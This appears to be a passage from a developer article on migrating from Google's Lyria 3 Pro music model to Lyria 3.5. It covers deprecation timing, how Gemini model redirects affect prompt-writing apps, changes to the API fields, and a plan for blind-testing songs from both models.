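| Lyria 3 Clip | Preview | Yes, for 30-second clips |
| Lyria 3 Pro | Preview, replaced by Lyria 3.5 | No |
| Lyria 3.5 | Stable | Yes, for full songs |

Google's changelog up to 13 October gives no shutdown date for either March model, and Releasebot's copy of the entries from 27 October to 3 December doesn't mention Lyria. The deprecations Google announced on 1 December were for Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Lyria notice could have appeared between 13 and 27 October, but OpenRouter's uptime figures suggest that both models were still answering at least some requests in late November.

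The lack of a shutdown date is only mildly reassuring. Google gave no shutdown date for three Veo 3.1 previews until the end of September, when it set the date for 22 October, about three weeks away.

The December deprecations can still affect a music app that uses a text model to write its prompts. Since 1 December, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charged that model's prices. An app that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn "a song for my gran" into a detailed prompt now gets that prompt from Flash-Lite, so its songs may change even though Lyria hasn't. Some requests could also fail, because the newer model no longer accepts certain settings.

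### Moving from Lyria 3 Pro to Lyria 3.5

For a program that already uses the current response format, the move takes one line:

```python
result = google_ai.interactions.create(
    model="lyria-3.5",  # previously "lyria-3-pro-preview"
    input="A two-minute brass band march about a runaway goat.",
)
```

A program written for the Interactions API in March and never updated needs more work:

| Part of the program | March 2026 | Now |
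|---|---|---|
| Model ID | `lyria-3-pro-preview` | `lyria-3.5` |
| Python or JavaScript library | Version 1 | Version 2.0.0 or later |
| List that contains the song | `outputs` | `steps` |
| Field for requesting audio | `response_modalities` | `response_format` |

Programs can keep using `generateContent`, which Google supports for both current models. Their developers need to change the model ID and, if a program uses WAV files, check that the new model still returns them.

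Google's September announcement mentions the Gemini API, AI Studio and Google Vids, but not Vertex AI, so Vertex AI customers will first need to check whether they can use Lyria 3.5.

Testing the prompts matters more than testing the code. A developer could take 20 typical prompts and generate three songs from each on both models, which makes 120 songs and costs $9.60. Colleagues can then compare the songs without knowing which model made each one. This is best done soon, because developers won't be able to generate new songs with Lyria 3 Pro once Google shuts it down.
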